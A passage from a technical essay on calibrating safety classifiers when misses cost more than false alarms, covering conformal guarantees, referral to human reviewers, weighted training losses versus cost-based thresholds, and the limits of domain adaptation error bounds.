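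The guarantee also covers only the average miss rate across different kinds of danger. Both of Sandireddy's detectors met the 5% ceiling overall but missed 8.2% and 8.6% of images with only smoke, and under 1% of images with both fire and smoke. Faint smoke is often the first sign of a fire, so the detectors were weakest where an early warning would help most. A separate threshold for each kind of danger would fix this if there were enough examples of each. With too few, a guarantee for each subset becomes uninformative, as *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) notes.

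Standard conformal prediction gives each case a set of possible labels and guarantees that, say, 90% of the sets contain the true one. This guarantee averages over safe and dangerous cases together, so, like accuracy, it mostly reflects the common class. In *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention*, Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal (2026) found that the sets could include the true label for under 1% of rare-class cases. Calibrating each class separately raised that share by an average of 61.7 percentage points across 15 data sets.

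#### When the data shift

All of this assumes that future dangerous cases resemble the held-out ones. *ConformalGuard* (2026), a study of email filtering, bounds how much a shift can raise the false alarm rate, and the same reasoning applies to misses. If the held-out and future distributions differ by a total variation distance of ε, meaning that no event's probability differs by more than ε between them, the error rate can rise from δ to at most δ + ε. With a ceiling of 5% and a shift of 10 percentage points, the system could miss up to 15% of dangerous cases. Since ε is usually unknown, the bound shows how easily a shift can weaken the original guarantee but doesn't provide a new one.

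The guarantee from conformal risk control can fail in practice. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) tested ways of controlling the risk from language-model agents that use software tools. On sets of tools that were not in the calibration data, a single threshold chosen by conformal risk control stayed within its risk budget in 12 of 24 conditions. A single fixed threshold stayed within budget in 14, and separate fixed thresholds for each role did so in 19.

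If only the mix of inputs has changed, and by a known amount, the team can restore the guarantee by giving more weight to the held-out cases that resemble the new ones. Otherwise, the team needs new dangerous cases from the setting where the system is now used. Monitoring helps the team notice a shift, but *ConformalGuard* points out that it does not make the old threshold valid again.

### Referring the case to a person

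So far the system has had to pass or flag each case. It could also abstain, and leave the decision to a person or a further test. Let c be the cost of doing so, again in units of one false alarm, and suppose for now that the person is always right. Referral is the best choice when c is less than both rp and 1 − p, that is, when

c/r < p < 1 − c.

Pauker and Kassirer derived thresholds of this kind in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). The doctor withholds treatment below the lower threshold, treats above the upper one and orders a test in between.

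In Habbema's example, the test is an X-ray of the veins that kills 0.2% of patients. That is a fifth of the risk from needless treatment, so c is 0.2 and the thresholds are 2.5% and 80%. Without the test, the doctor would treat everyone whose probability of a clot is above 11.1%. With it, patients between 2.5% and 11.1% who have a clot now get treated, and patients between 11.1% and 80% who don't have one no longer get anticoagulants. Referral can therefore reduce misses and false alarms at the same time, which changing the threshold on the same classifier cannot do.

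Referral is less useful when the reviewer makes mistakes, so Singh and colleagues add the expected harm of those mistakes to the cost of each referral. If the test in Habbema's example gave the wrong answer 5% of the time, the range for referral would shrink to between 3.3% and 56%, and at an error rate of about 39% it would disappear. The cost c can also rise with the number of referrals, since reviewers with a long queue take longer to reach the urgent cases.

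Singh and colleagues also give a break-even cost per review, which is the harm that referral prevents, before counting the cost of review, divided by the number of referrals. Referral is worthwhile if each review costs less than that. Their system sets a separate conformal threshold for each class, one to limit misses and the other to limit false alarms, and refers cases where the two do not agree on a single label.

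A safeguard meant to refer doubtful cases can easily refer the wrong ones. Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, study a system that helps security analysts decide which alerts to investigate. They weight a miss ten times as heavily as a false alarm (r = 10), so the system escalates alerts with a calibrated probability of at least 9.1%. As an additional safeguard, it also escalates alerts with a probability between 45% and 55%, which they define as highly uncertain. This safeguard never changes a decision, because the doubtful cases are the ones near 9% and alerts in the 45–55% range are already far above the threshold.

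### When nobody knows the cost ratio

A serious objection is that r is usually a guess. Nobody has measured how many blocked harmless messages are as bad as one answered request for a weapon, and people who agree on the facts may disagree about the ratio. The objection applies most directly to the formula 1/(1 + r), but it also applies to the alternatives.

#### Using a range

An exact ratio is often unnecessary. According to Gouvernet and colleagues, Pauker and Kassirer argued that their model was usable without exact values because a doctor can vary the assumptions and see whether the decision changes. Habbema does this for the blood clot. If r is between 5 and 15, the threshold is between about 6% and 17%. The doctor should treat patients above that range and not those below it, so the exact ratio matters only for patients within it.

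Underestimating r can do more harm per case than overestimating it by the same factor. Suppose the true ratio is 99. A team that uses 990 will wrongly flag cases with a risk between 0.1% and 1%, and each of these mistakes is at most 0.9 times as bad as a false alarm. A team that uses 9.9 will wrongly pass cases with a risk between 1% and 9%, and each of these can be up to 8 times as bad as a false alarm. This favors choosing a ratio at the high end of the range. But there may be many more cases with a risk between 0.1% and 1% than between 1% and 9%, so a team should count both groups before choosing a high ratio for this reason.

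Referral makes uncertainty about r matter less. With the X-ray available, the upper threshold in Habbema's example stays at 80% whatever r is, and the lower one rises only from 1.3% to 4% as r falls from 15 to 5. A patient with a 10% risk, whose treatment was in dispute without the X-ray, gets the X-ray at any r in that range. The team needs to know c, the cost of a review, but this is easier to measure than the harm of a missed danger.

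#### Inferring the ratio from current practice

Another reply is that people who already make these decisions have a cost ratio, even if they have never stated it. If they act whenever the probability reaches t, they behave as if r were (1 − t)/t. A threshold of 50% implies a ratio of 1. Chowdhury and Tanvir simulate analysts who escalate an alert only when its score is at least 70%, and describe this threshold as typical of cautious practice. If the scores were calibrated, this would imply r = 0.43, so the analysts would be treating a missed attack as less than half as bad as a wasted investigation.

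Few security teams would defend that ratio, so inferring values from practice is more useful for checking them than for setting them. It can show that a team's threshold is inconsistent with its stated priorities. The inconsistency may also come from the scores, since a score of 70% from an uncalibrated model could correspond to almost any true risk.

#### Setting a ceiling instead

A ceiling on misses also implies a ratio for how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, even though the designer only has to say how many misses are tolerable. *Neyman-Pearson Multi-class Classification via Cost-sensitive Learning* (2021) uses this connection to solve problems with ceilings by turning them into problems with costs. It is often easier to get agreement on a ceiling such as "no more than 5%" than on a ratio.

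The fire detectors show how to calculate the implied ratio. With the simplest alarm rule, one of them had these results:

| Ceiling on misses | Actual miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.8% | 1.3% |
| 5% | 4.8% | 2.3% |
| 1% | 0.9% | 9.2% |

Tightening a ceiling reduces harm if r is greater than R, the number of false alarms traded for each miss. This break-even ratio depends on how many images contain fire or smoke:

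| Images with fire or smoke | From 10% to 5% pays if r is above | From 5% to 1% pays if r is above |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| 1% | 20 | 175 |
| 0.1% | 200 | 1,770 |

If 1% of images show fire or smoke, a designer who prefers the 5% ceiling to the other two is acting as if a missed image were between 20 and 175 times as harmful as a false alarm. If half the images do, the same choice implies a ratio between 0.2 and 1.8, which treats a miss as less than twice as harmful as a false alarm. The ratio also depends on the classifier. For the other detector, the range is about 12 to 136 when 1% of images show fire or smoke.

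The last step adds so many false alarms partly because the detectors found nothing at all in some images of distant fires or thin smoke. To catch images with almost no score, the threshold has to fall almost to zero, which lets in many false alarms. A designer who picks 1% because it sounds safe may not realise how many. Anyone who sets a ceiling should therefore work out how many extra false alarms it implies for each miss it prevents, and ask the people who will live with the alarms and the misses whether they accept that ratio.

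## Unequal costs in the training loss or in the decision

Engineers can include the cost ratio in the training loss as well as in the decision threshold. The loss is a penalty calculated by comparing the model's score q for each training case with the true label, and training adjusts the model to reduce the average penalty. Including the cost ratio in the loss therefore affects which cases the model learns to tell apart. A threshold applied later can't recover a distinction the model never learned, because it uses only the model's scores.

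### What common losses reward

The simplest loss is the 0–1 loss, which counts errors. It is hard to train with because a small change to the model usually leaves the count the same, so the count provides no information about which direction to adjust the model. Engineers therefore use smoother losses. The last column below gives the score that minimises the expected penalty when a case has a true risk of 10%.

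| Loss | Penalty if dangerous | Penalty if safe | Best score at 10% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 loss | 1 if q is below 50% | 1 if q is 50% or more | anything below 50% |
| Absolute error | 1 − q | q | 0% |
| Squared error | (1 − q)² | q² | 10% |
| Cross-entropy | −log q | −log(1 − q) | 10% |
| Cross-entropy weighted 99 to 1 | −99 log q | −log(1 − q) | 92% |
| Focal loss | −(1 − q)² log q | −q² log(1 − q) | 31% |
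| Asymmetric focal loss | −log q | −q² log(1 − q) | 31% |

A loss is a proper scoring rule if reporting the true probability always minimises the expected penalty, and strictly proper if no other report does as well. Squared error and cross-entropy are strictly proper, but absolute error isn't proper. Levinstein (2017), in *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility*, gives the example of drawing one ball from an urn that holds a red, a green and a blue one. Giving each colour a probability of one third results in a total absolute error of 4/3, whichever ball is drawn, while giving each a probability of zero results in an error of only 1. A safety classifier trained on absolute error would learn to report 0% for any danger that is less likely than not.

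Class-weighted cross-entropy multiplies the penalty for dangerous cases by a weight w. The score that minimizes this loss corresponds to odds w times the true odds. At w = 99, a true risk of 1% becomes a score of 50%, so the default 50% threshold already treats a missed dangerous case as 99 times as bad as a false alarm (r = 99). Lowering the threshold to 1% as well would apply that factor twice and flag every case with a true risk above about 0.01%.

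Caplin, Martin and Marx (2022), in *Calibrating for Class Weights by Modeling Machine Learning*, checked this on networks that detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. They weighted pneumonia 1, 9 or 99 times as heavily as its absence. Only the unweighted scores were calibrated. The weighted scores were wrong by about the amount the formula predicts, and dividing their odds by the weight w restored calibration.

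Focal loss shrinks the penalty for cases the model already classifies well. *Improved Balanced Classification with Theoretically Grounded Loss Functions* (2025) lists it among the losses that let a model concentrate on hard cases, which are often from the rarer class. With the squared factors in the table, a case the model gets right with 90% confidence carries 1% of its normal penalty. But focal loss also pulls the scores towards 50%. A true risk of 1% becomes a score of about 15%, so the 10% threshold for r = 9 would flag every case with a true risk above about 0.3%.

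The asymmetric version in the table discounts only the safe cases. Its default threshold of 50% corresponds to a true risk of 37%, which is the right cutoff if a miss is about 1.7 times as bad as a false alarm. Few teams that use these losses will have chosen that ratio deliberately, so teams should recalibrate the scores before applying a cost-based threshold.

### Losses as mixtures of thresholds

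Every proper loss gives some weight to each decision threshold. Buja, Stuetzle and Shen (2005), in *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification*, explain this by starting with a single threshold c. A miss costs 1 − c and a false alarm costs c, which are the costs for which c is the best threshold. The loss is the total of these costs over all thresholds from 0 to 1, with each threshold weighted by ω(c).

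A dangerous case with score q is a miss at every threshold above q, and a safe case with score q is a false alarm at every threshold below q. The total penalties are therefore:

- dangerous case: ∫ (1 − c) ω(c) dc, from q to 1
- safe case: ∫ c ω(c) dc, from 0 to q

If ω(c) = 1/[c(1 − c)], these integrals are −log q and −log(1 − q), the two cases of the cross-entropy loss. A constant weight of 2 gives squared error, and putting all the weight on c = 50% gives the 0–1 loss. Buja and colleagues credit the general result to Mark Schervish, who proved in 1989 that essentially every proper scoring rule has this form.

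Levinstein interprets the weights as the decisions a person expects to face. Someone who thinks there is a 30% chance of rain may have to decide whether to carry an umbrella or to drive instead of walking, and each decision has its own threshold. A scoring rule averages the losses from such decisions. Choosing a training loss therefore means guessing which cost ratios the system will face.

Squared error and cross-entropy weight thresholds quite differently. Squared error gives only a tenth of its weight to thresholds below 10%, where r is above 9. Cross-entropy gives the range from 1% to 8.3% as much weight as the range from 50% to 90%, because the odds rise ninefold in both. Squared error gives the lower range less than a fifth of the weight of the upper one. This makes cross-entropy the better neutral loss when misses are very harmful. But its weight grows without limit near 0% and 100%,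 and Buja and colleagues warn that trying to do well at both extremes can make a simple model bad at both.

Class weighting changes these weights too. Once the scores have been converted back to true probabilities, weighted cross-entropy has

ω(c) = w / [c(1 − c)(1 + (w − 1)c)].

At w = 99, this is 50 times the unweighted value at a threshold of 1%, but only twice at 50%. So class weighting shifts the scores, which has the same effect as moving the threshold, and also makes the model concentrate on telling low-risk cases apart. Correcting the scores afterwards undoes the shift but not the change in what the model learned. The dispute over where to put the costs is about whether that change helps.

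### The argument for weighting the loss

A model that could learn the exact risk of every case would work well at any threshold, so weighting the training loss would make no difference. Real models have limited capacity and must make some mistakes. Supporters of weighted training want those mistakes to occur where they do the least harm.

Buja and colleagues illustrate this with artificial data designed by Hand and Vinciotti. The cases are points in a square, and the risk depends on a point's direction from one corner, so the lines of equal risk fan out from that corner. Logistic regression, a simple model that adds up weighted inputs, can only produce parallel lines of equal risk. When it is trained with cross-entropy, its 30% line has the wrong angle because it is roughly parallel to the true 50% line. Changing the threshold moves the line without changing its angle. When Buja and colleagues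 used a loss with most of its weight near 30%, the model's 30% line came close to the true 30% line.

Buja and colleagues also tested a loss that emphasised thresholds around 90% on real diabetes data. Over 200 random splits of the data for each method, it did clearly better than ordinary logistic regression at a threshold of 95%, and slightly worse at 50%. At 90% the advantage was borderline. A 95% threshold is right when a false alarm is 19 times as bad as a miss. In most safety problems a miss is worse, but the same method can target the low thresholds they need. Buja and colleagues expect less benefit for flexible models, which are better at fitting all the thresholds at once.

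Costs can also guide the choice of a model's settings. *Imbalanced Classification under Capacity Constraints* (2026) considers systems that can flag only a limited share of cases. If the scores are fixed, training under this limit gives the same classifier as training without it and setting the threshold later. But the scores often depend on settings, such as those of a nearest-neighbour classifier. Choosing these settings under the limit gave better results on one data set at every level of imbalance, with the largest improvement when the rare class was rarest. A team using a neutral loss can apply the same idea by training several models and keeping the one with the lowest expected harm on held-out cases.

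### The argument for applying costs afterwards

Autor and colleagues argue that weighted training can give worse results even on the weighted loss it is meant to minimise. They trained a 121-layer network to sort 91,324 chest X-rays by disease, and fine-tuned an image model on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard small-image datasets. In most tests they made one class 99 times as important as any other. In one other X-ray test they weighted each class by its rarity.

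For each test, they trained one version of the model with the weights in the cross-entropy loss and another without weights. They then multiplied the second version's probability for each class by that class's weight and rescaled the results to add up to 1. They ran each version five times. The table shows the average weighted loss on test images and the average "classification utility", which scores correct classifications by importance.

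| Emphasised class | Loss, weighted training | Loss, weights afterwards | Reduction | Utility, weighted training | Utility, weights afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 7.0% | 0.292 | 0.309 |
| Pneumothorax | 0.370 | 0.347 | 6.2% | 0.355 | 0.363 |
| Cardiomegaly | 0.401 | 0.383 | 4.5% | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Infiltration | 0.214 | 0.211 | 1.4% | 0.597 | 0.597 |
| All diseases, by rarity | 0.723 | 0.696 | 3.7% | 0.125 | 0.130 |
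| Cat (CIFAR-10) | 0.033 | 0.024 | 27.3% | 0.988 | 0.989 |
| Maple tree (CIFAR-100) | 0.188 | 0.159 | 15.4% | 0.960 | 0.969 |

In every test except infiltration, the worst of the five runs that applied the weights after training had a lower loss than the best of the five that applied them during training. A team still has to account for the costs, because for pneumonia the unweighted model did worse than the weighted one until Autor and colleagues adjusted its predictions.

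The proposed explanation is that the model has to learn how likely each class is and then choose what score to report. The weights give the right incentive for choosing but weaken the incentive for learning. With two classes and a 99-to-1 weighting, the best score for a case with a 50% risk is 99%. If the model learns that the risk is really 60%, the best score becomes 99.3%, but switching to it hardly lowers the penalty. Training follows the slope of the loss, which is close to zero here. In the extreme case where only one class has any weight, the model can always answer 100%, and learning more about the images doesn't reduce the loss any further.

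But a system with a 1% threshold flags both a 50% risk and a 60% risk, so a flat slope between them supports the argument only if the features that separate these cases also help separate a 0.5% risk from a 2% risk, where the decision changes. That is plausible for images, but the experiments do not test it directly. Autor and colleagues note that weighting strengthens the incentive to learn at extreme probabilities, so it might help when the early stages of learning are easy.

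Noise is another possible explanation. Only about 0.3% of the training X-rays, roughly 190 images, were labelled as pneumonia, and a model trained with 99 times the weight on these images may learn their peculiarities. Autor and colleagues reject a related statistical explanation because it predicts that unweighted training would do better even without the later adjustment. But noise could make weighted training worse than unweighted training with a later adjustment and still leave it better than unweighted training without one.

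The practical effect may also be small for safety monitors, most of which only separate dangerous cases from safe ones. All the tests in the table had more than two classes. When three of the same economists studied pneumonia as a two-class problem, they found a statistically significant but "economically small" effect. Even with many classes, average utility did not change for cardiomegaly or infiltration. Autor and colleagues also used the test images to pick the best point in each training run, which makes both versions look better than they would in use. Their results are a good reason not to assume that weighted training is better, but only weak evidence that it would harm a two-class monitor.

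### Separating the loss from the threshold

*Adaptive Cost-Sensitive Machine Learning for Autonomous Robot Navigation Failure Prediction* (Ferzana, 2026) reports a much larger benefit from weighted training. The task was to predict whether a simulated robot would stray from its path or nearly hit something in the next five seconds. Ferzana gave a near-miss a cost of 5 and a path deviation a cost of 1, and weighted near-misses 11 times as heavily as normal driving. For logistic regression, recall of near-misses rose from 85.1% to 98.5%.

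However, that comparison left the ordinary model at its default threshold. Ferzana also tested the ordinary model with a different threshold, as well as an adaptive version whose weights depend on speed, distance to obstacles and sensor quality:

| Logistic regression | Near-miss recall | False-alarm rate | Cost of missed failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, default threshold | 85.1% | 14.3% | 1,940 |
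| Ordinary, moved threshold | 91.8% | 23.7% | 1,044 |
| Fixed cost weights | 98.5% | 33.3% | 313 |
| Adaptive cost weights | 99.8% | 49.9% | 82 |

Moving the threshold gave half of the improvement in recall without changing the loss. The fixed weights gave the rest but also caused more false alarms, and the AUC fell from 0.943 to 0.934. When Ferzana compared the two weighted models at the same false-alarm rate, the adaptive weights' advantage in recall almost disappeared (98.6% against 98.4%). The study doesn't include the same comparison for the ordinary model.

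The published figures set a rough limit on how well the ordinary model could have done. A straight line through its two operating points reaches a recall of 98.6% at a false-alarm rate of 33.3%. ROC curves normally flatten as the false-alarm rate rises, so the true figure is probably lower, and the weights may have helped the model to detect near-misses. The ordinary model learned only whether something would go wrong, so its training did not reward scoring a near-miss above a path deviation. But a neutral loss could also handle this if the model predicted the two kinds of failure separately and the system applied the costs afterwards.

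Whether the weighted model is safer overall depends on the base rate. On Ferzana's test data, where 43% of cases are failures, the weighted model does less total harm than the ordinary model at its default threshold if a near-miss is more than about 3.5 times as bad as a false alarm. But only 8% of cases in the original simulation were failures. With that mix, a near-miss would have to be more than about 32 times as bad.

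A more flexible model helped more than the weights did. Without cost weights, 98% of the flags from XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, were correct, compared with 69% for the weighted logistic regression. XGBoost also caught 99.8% of near misses, so adding weights could hardly improve its recall. This fits Buja and colleagues' expectation that simple models have the most to gain from weighting.

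*The Real-World-Weight Cross-Entropy Loss Function* (Ho and Wookey, 2020) has a similar problem with thresholds. Ho and Wookey trained small networks to recognise one handwritten digit, which made up 1% of the images and stood in for a rare disease. A miss cost $2,000 and a false alarm $100, so r was 20.

| | Misses | False alarms | Error rate | Cost per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral loss, 50% threshold | 45.4 | 12.7 | 0.37% | $5.78 |
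| Neutral loss, threshold with best F1 | 31.7 | 20.3 | 0.33% | $4.11 |
| Cost-weighted loss | 16.1 | 127.2 | 0.91% | $2.81 |

The most accurate option costs 46% more than the least accurate one, but this doesn't show that the costs should be in the training loss. The right threshold for calibrated scores at r = 20 is 4.8%, which Ho and Wookey did not try. Even the threshold chosen for F1, without regard to the dollar costs, achieved more than half of the saving.

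A fair test would use held-out cases to find the best threshold for each model, and then compare their expected harm on new cases.

### When the weights stop working

Weights in the loss may have almost no effect on a large network that trains for long enough. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs, with either class weighted up to 256 times as heavily as the other. The weights changed the predictions early in training, but after 1,000 passes through the data, most of the weighted networks classified about as many images as dogs as an unweighted network did.

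The reason is that a large network can classify every training case correctly, so it doesn't have to trade accuracy on one class for accuracy on the other. Cross-entropy keeps falling as the scores become more extreme, and most of the remaining loss eventually comes from the cases nearest the boundary. For linear models on separable data, theory shows that the boundary ends up as far as possible from the nearest cases on both sides, so its position depends on where those cases are, not on their weights in the loss.

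Byrd and Lipton also checked whether the networks agreed on individual images. For each weighting, they took a majority vote over networks trained from nine random starting points. On average, 82% of these votes agreed on a test image, compared with 78% of networks with the same weighting but different starting points. A language model they fine-tuned to recognise paraphrases showed the same fading effect.

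In *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (2021), Xu, Ye and Ruan later explained formally why the effect of weighting fades. The effect lasts when the model can't separate the classes. For example, in *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), logistic regression trained on overlapping classes still favoured the more heavily weighted class at the end of training.

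A team might weight misses 99 times as heavily in the loss and leave the threshold at 50%, assuming the loss already accounts for the costs. This can be dangerous if the effect of the weights has faded, because the system then behaves as if misses and false alarms were equally bad. Dividing the odds by 99 to correct the scores would make things worse, because the scores no longer contain the shift this is meant to undo.

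Regularisation discourages a network from fitting its training data too closely, and some kinds can preserve part of the weights' effect. Byrd and Lipton found this with a penalty on large parameters and with batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network, but not with randomly switching off units during training. They object that the effective cost ratio then depends on the strength of the regularisation, which has no obvious connection to the harm of a miss. Caplin and colleagues' pneumonia networks responded to the weights as the formula predicts, so a team has to check the effect on its own model.

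A common compromise is to keep a large trained network fixed and retrain only its last layer. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, show that weights still work here if the last layer can't separate the data, but that they need to be larger than usual. Their aim is to give both classes the same error rate. The conventional weight for this is (1 − π)/π, the number of safe cases per dangerous one. If k is the number of inputs to the last layer divided by the number of training cases, the weight should instead be

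w = (1 − π)/π + [(1 − π)/π − 1] × k/(2π − k).

If 1% of cases are dangerous and there are 100 training cases per input variable, the weight on dangerous cases that makes the error rates equal is 197, not 99, the ratio of safe to dangerous cases. With 50 or fewer training cases per input variable, no finite weight makes the error rates equal. These figures come from a formula that assumes squared error and idealised, bell-shaped data, but in experiments, classifiers trained on photographs also needed larger weights when there were fewer training cases.

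For a large network that separates dangerous cases from safe ones, it is better to start with a loss that weights misses and false alarms equally, then recalibrate the model and set a cost-based threshold. The team can measure how a threshold changes misses and false alarms on held-out cases, whereas the effect of a training weight depends on the size of the network, the amount of data and the length of training. Weighted training is more likely to be worth trying with a simple model, where it can change the direction of the decision boundary and not just shift it as a threshold does.

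## Domain adaptation and what its error bounds leave out

To recalibrate a model or choose its threshold, a team needs labelled cases from the setting where the model will be used, but it often has none. For example, a hospital may buy a classifier that another hospital trained, or a company may screen its chats with a guard model trained on another company's. Unsupervised domain adaptation is meant to fit a classifier to the new setting (the target domain) using labelled cases from the old setting (the source domain) and only unlabelled cases from the new one.

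The best-known theoretical result in domain adaptation limits how much the error rate can rise in the target domain. It does not separately limit how many dangerous cases the classifier misses, so a method based on it can raise accuracy while missing most of them.

### The Ben-David bound

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, give the example of a spam filter that learns from current users' email and then has to work for a new user. For every classifier h in the family that a learning method can produce, they prove that

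target error ≤ source error + ½d + λ.

- The source error, S(h), is the share of source cases that h gets wrong. The target error, T(h), is the same for the target.
- The divergence d measures how different the two domains look to this family of classifiers. Any two classifiers disagree on some share of source cases and some share of target cases. The largest gap between these two shares, over all pairs in the family, is ½d.
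- The shared error λ belongs to the classifier b that has the lowest sum of source and target errors. λ is that sum, S(b) + T(b).

In the three-step proof, S(h, b) and T(h, b) are the shares of source and target cases on which h and b disagree.

1. T(h) ≤ T(h, b) + T(b). If h is wrong about a target case, then either b is wrong too or the two disagree.
2. T(h, b) ≤ S(h, b) + ½d. By definition, no pair's disagreement differs between the domains by more than ½d.
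3. S(h, b) ≤ S(h) + S(b). If two classifiers disagree about a case, at least one of them is wrong.

Putting the steps together gives T(h) ≤ S(h) + ½d + S(b) + T(b), and the last two terms are λ.

A team can estimate d without target labels, because it can check whether two classifiers disagree without knowing which is right. But the estimate needs a margin for sampling error, and that margin can be large. For a simple family of classifiers (one with a VC dimension, a measure of flexibility, of 10) and 100,000 unlabelled cases from each domain, the margin at 95% confidence adds about 20 percentage points to the bound.

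The shared error λ is a harder problem, since measuring it requires target labels. Ben-David and colleagues treat a low λ as a condition for adaptation, because if no classifier does well in both domains, training on source data can't be expected to work. Later theory has mostly kept a term of this kind. A table of results in *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) marks 16 of 24 entries as containing a term that cannot be estimated.

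### How many misses a small error allows

Suppose a team somehow knows all three terms: a source error of 0.5%, a ½d of 1% and a λ of 0.5%. The target error is then at most 2%. If π′ is the base rate in the target, the target error equals π′m + (1 − π′)f. Neither part can exceed the total, so

m ≤ (target error)/π′ and f ≤ (target error)/(1 − π′).

A guaranteed error of 2% therefore allows the following:

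| Dangerous share of target cases | Highest possible miss rate | Highest possible false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4% | 4% |
| 5% | 40% | 2.1% |
| 1% | 100% | 2.0% |

At a 1% base rate, the classifier could miss every danger and still have an error rate of only 1%, half the guaranteed maximum. The same guarantee keeps the false alarm rate to about 2%. When danger is rare, the bound therefore limits false alarms well but does not limit misses, which are more harmful. To keep the miss rate below 5% at this base rate, the three terms would have to add up to no more than 0.05%.

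### Putting the cost ratio into the proof

A natural fix is to redo the proof with harm in place of error, but λ then takes an awkward form when some errors do more harm than others. Ben-David and colleagues remark that the form of λ comes from the triangle inequality for classification error, and that other losses give other forms.

The harm of one classifier judged against another can be defined as r for each case that the first passes and the second flags, plus 1 for each case that the first flags and the second passes. Judging a classifier against the true labels gives its ordinary harm. The triangle inequality still holds, so the harm of h judged against the true labels is at most the harm of h judged against b plus the harm of b judged against the true labels. Steps 1 and 2 therefore still hold when D replaces ½d, where D is the largest difference between the domains in the harm of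 one classifier judged against another.

Step 3 needs a limit on the harm of h judged against b in the source. The triangle inequality gives the harm of h judged against the truth, plus the harm of the truth judged against b. This last term treats b's answers as correct and the true labels as predictions. It charges r when b flags a safe case and 1 when b passes a dangerous one, which is the wrong way round. With equal costs the order makes no difference, but here the result is

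target harm of h ≤ source harm of h + D + target harm of b + source harm of b with its costs swapped.

If b has miss rate m and false-alarm rate f in the source, its swapped harm is πm + r(1 − π)f. With r = 99 and a base rate of 1% in both domains, a shared classifier that misses no unsafe cases but flags 5% of safe ones has a real harm of about 0.05 units per case and a swapped harm of 4.9. Flagging everything would cause only 0.99 units of real harm, so the bound is useless here even though an excellent cautious classifier exists for both domains.

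D is also a problem. If the share of cases that h passes and b flags is one percentage point higher in the target than in the source, that alone can add 0.99 units to the bound. Multiplying the original bound by r is simpler but no better, since a 2% error becomes 1.98 units of harm. A team that needs assurance about misses can't get it from this kind of proof, though the weak guarantee doesn't indicate how the classifier will actually behave.

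### Feature alignment

Many adaptation methods are designed to reduce the first two terms of the bound directly. A domain-adversarial neural network (DANN) has three parts: a feature extractor that turns each input into a list of numbers, a classifier that predicts the label from those numbers, and a discriminator that predicts which domain the input came from. Training adjusts the extractor so that its features make the label easier to predict on labelled source cases and the domain harder to predict. If this succeeds completely, source and target features have the same distribution, and the divergence is zero.

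The remaining term, λ, can grow during the same training. Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019) prove in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* that restricting classifiers to a learned set of features cannot lower λ and may raise it. The feature extractor discards whatever distinguishes the domains, some of which may be needed to recognise danger.

Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues construct an extreme one-dimensional case in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019). Source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and those above −½ have label 1, which can stand for danger. Target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and those below 1½ have label 1. A classifier that flags everything between −½ and 1½ is always right in both domains, so λ is 0.

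If the extractor adds 1 to every source input and subtracts 1 from every target input, both domains are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so they are perfectly aligned. But the dangerous inputs are above ½ in the source and below ½ in the target. Any label a classifier gives a point is therefore right in one domain and wrong in the other. Its error rates in the two domains add up to 100%, so a classifier with no source errors gets every target case wrong.

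Johansson and colleagues show that it may be impossible to detect such a failure from the training results. In their example, inputs are points in a square, and a point has label 1 if it is in the upper half. The source occupies the upper-left and lower-right quarters, and the target occupies the other two. An extractor that keeps only the vertical coordinate and one that keeps only the horizontal coordinate both align the domains perfectly and allow zero source error. However, the resulting classifier is always right on the target if it uses the vertical coordinate and always wrong if it uses the horizontal one. The source labels and unlabelled target cases provide no way to tell the two extractors apart.

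### When danger becomes more common

These examples need an unlucky extractor. A change in the base rate causes trouble for every extractor that aligns the features perfectly.

Suppose the features have the same distribution in both domains, but 1% of source cases and 5% of target cases are dangerous. A classifier with no source errors flags exactly 1% of source cases. Because its output depends only on the features, it also flags 1% of target cases. Since 5% of target cases are dangerous, it misses at least 80% of the dangerous ones.

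By comparison, an older, cautious monitor with no adaptation flags 12% of target cases and misses 2% of the dangerous ones. The table favors the aligned classifier by assuming that all its flags are correct.

| Per 10,000 target cases, 500 of them dangerous | Aligned classifier | Unadapted cautious monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Flags | 100 | 1,200 |
| Misses | 400 | 10 |
| False alarms | 0 | 710 |
| Accuracy | 96.0% | 92.8% |
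| Harm at r = 10 | 4,000 | 810 |

Replacing the cautious monitor removes 710 false alarms and adds 390 misses, so R is about 1.8. The more accurate classifier does more harm if a miss is more than 1.8 times as bad as a false alarm.

Lowering the aligned classifier's threshold may not recover the dangers it misses. Every source case that it passes is safe, so the source labels provide no basis for ranking the passed cases. If the 400 missed dangers are scattered evenly among the 9,900 passed cases, catching 98% of all dangers requires flagging 97.5% of those cases. The misses would be easier to recover if they lay near the decision boundary, but training does not ensure that they do.

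If the base rate instead falls from 5% to 1%, then by the same argument the aligned classifier must raise false alarms on at least 4% of target cases, though it may miss no dangerous ones. Teams often create this kind of gap by adding dangerous cases to their training data. If half the source cases are dangerous and the features align perfectly with a target where 1% are, a classifier with no source errors flags half of all target traffic. It may catch every dangerous case, but it is hardly usable.

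Alignment is imperfect in practice, so a classifier can catch more dangers than perfect alignment would allow. If the two feature distributions differ by a total variation distance of 2 percentage points, the classifier in the example can flag at most 3% of target cases, so it must miss at least 40% of dangers. It can catch all of them only if the distance is at least 4 points. Better alignment therefore raises the minimum miss rate.

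#### The published lower bound

Zhao and colleagues prove a general result of this kind. It uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions that runs from 0 to 1. Its square root is a distance. If the distance between the two domains' label distributions is at least as large as the distance between their feature distributions, then

source error + target error ≥ ½ (label distance − feature distance)².

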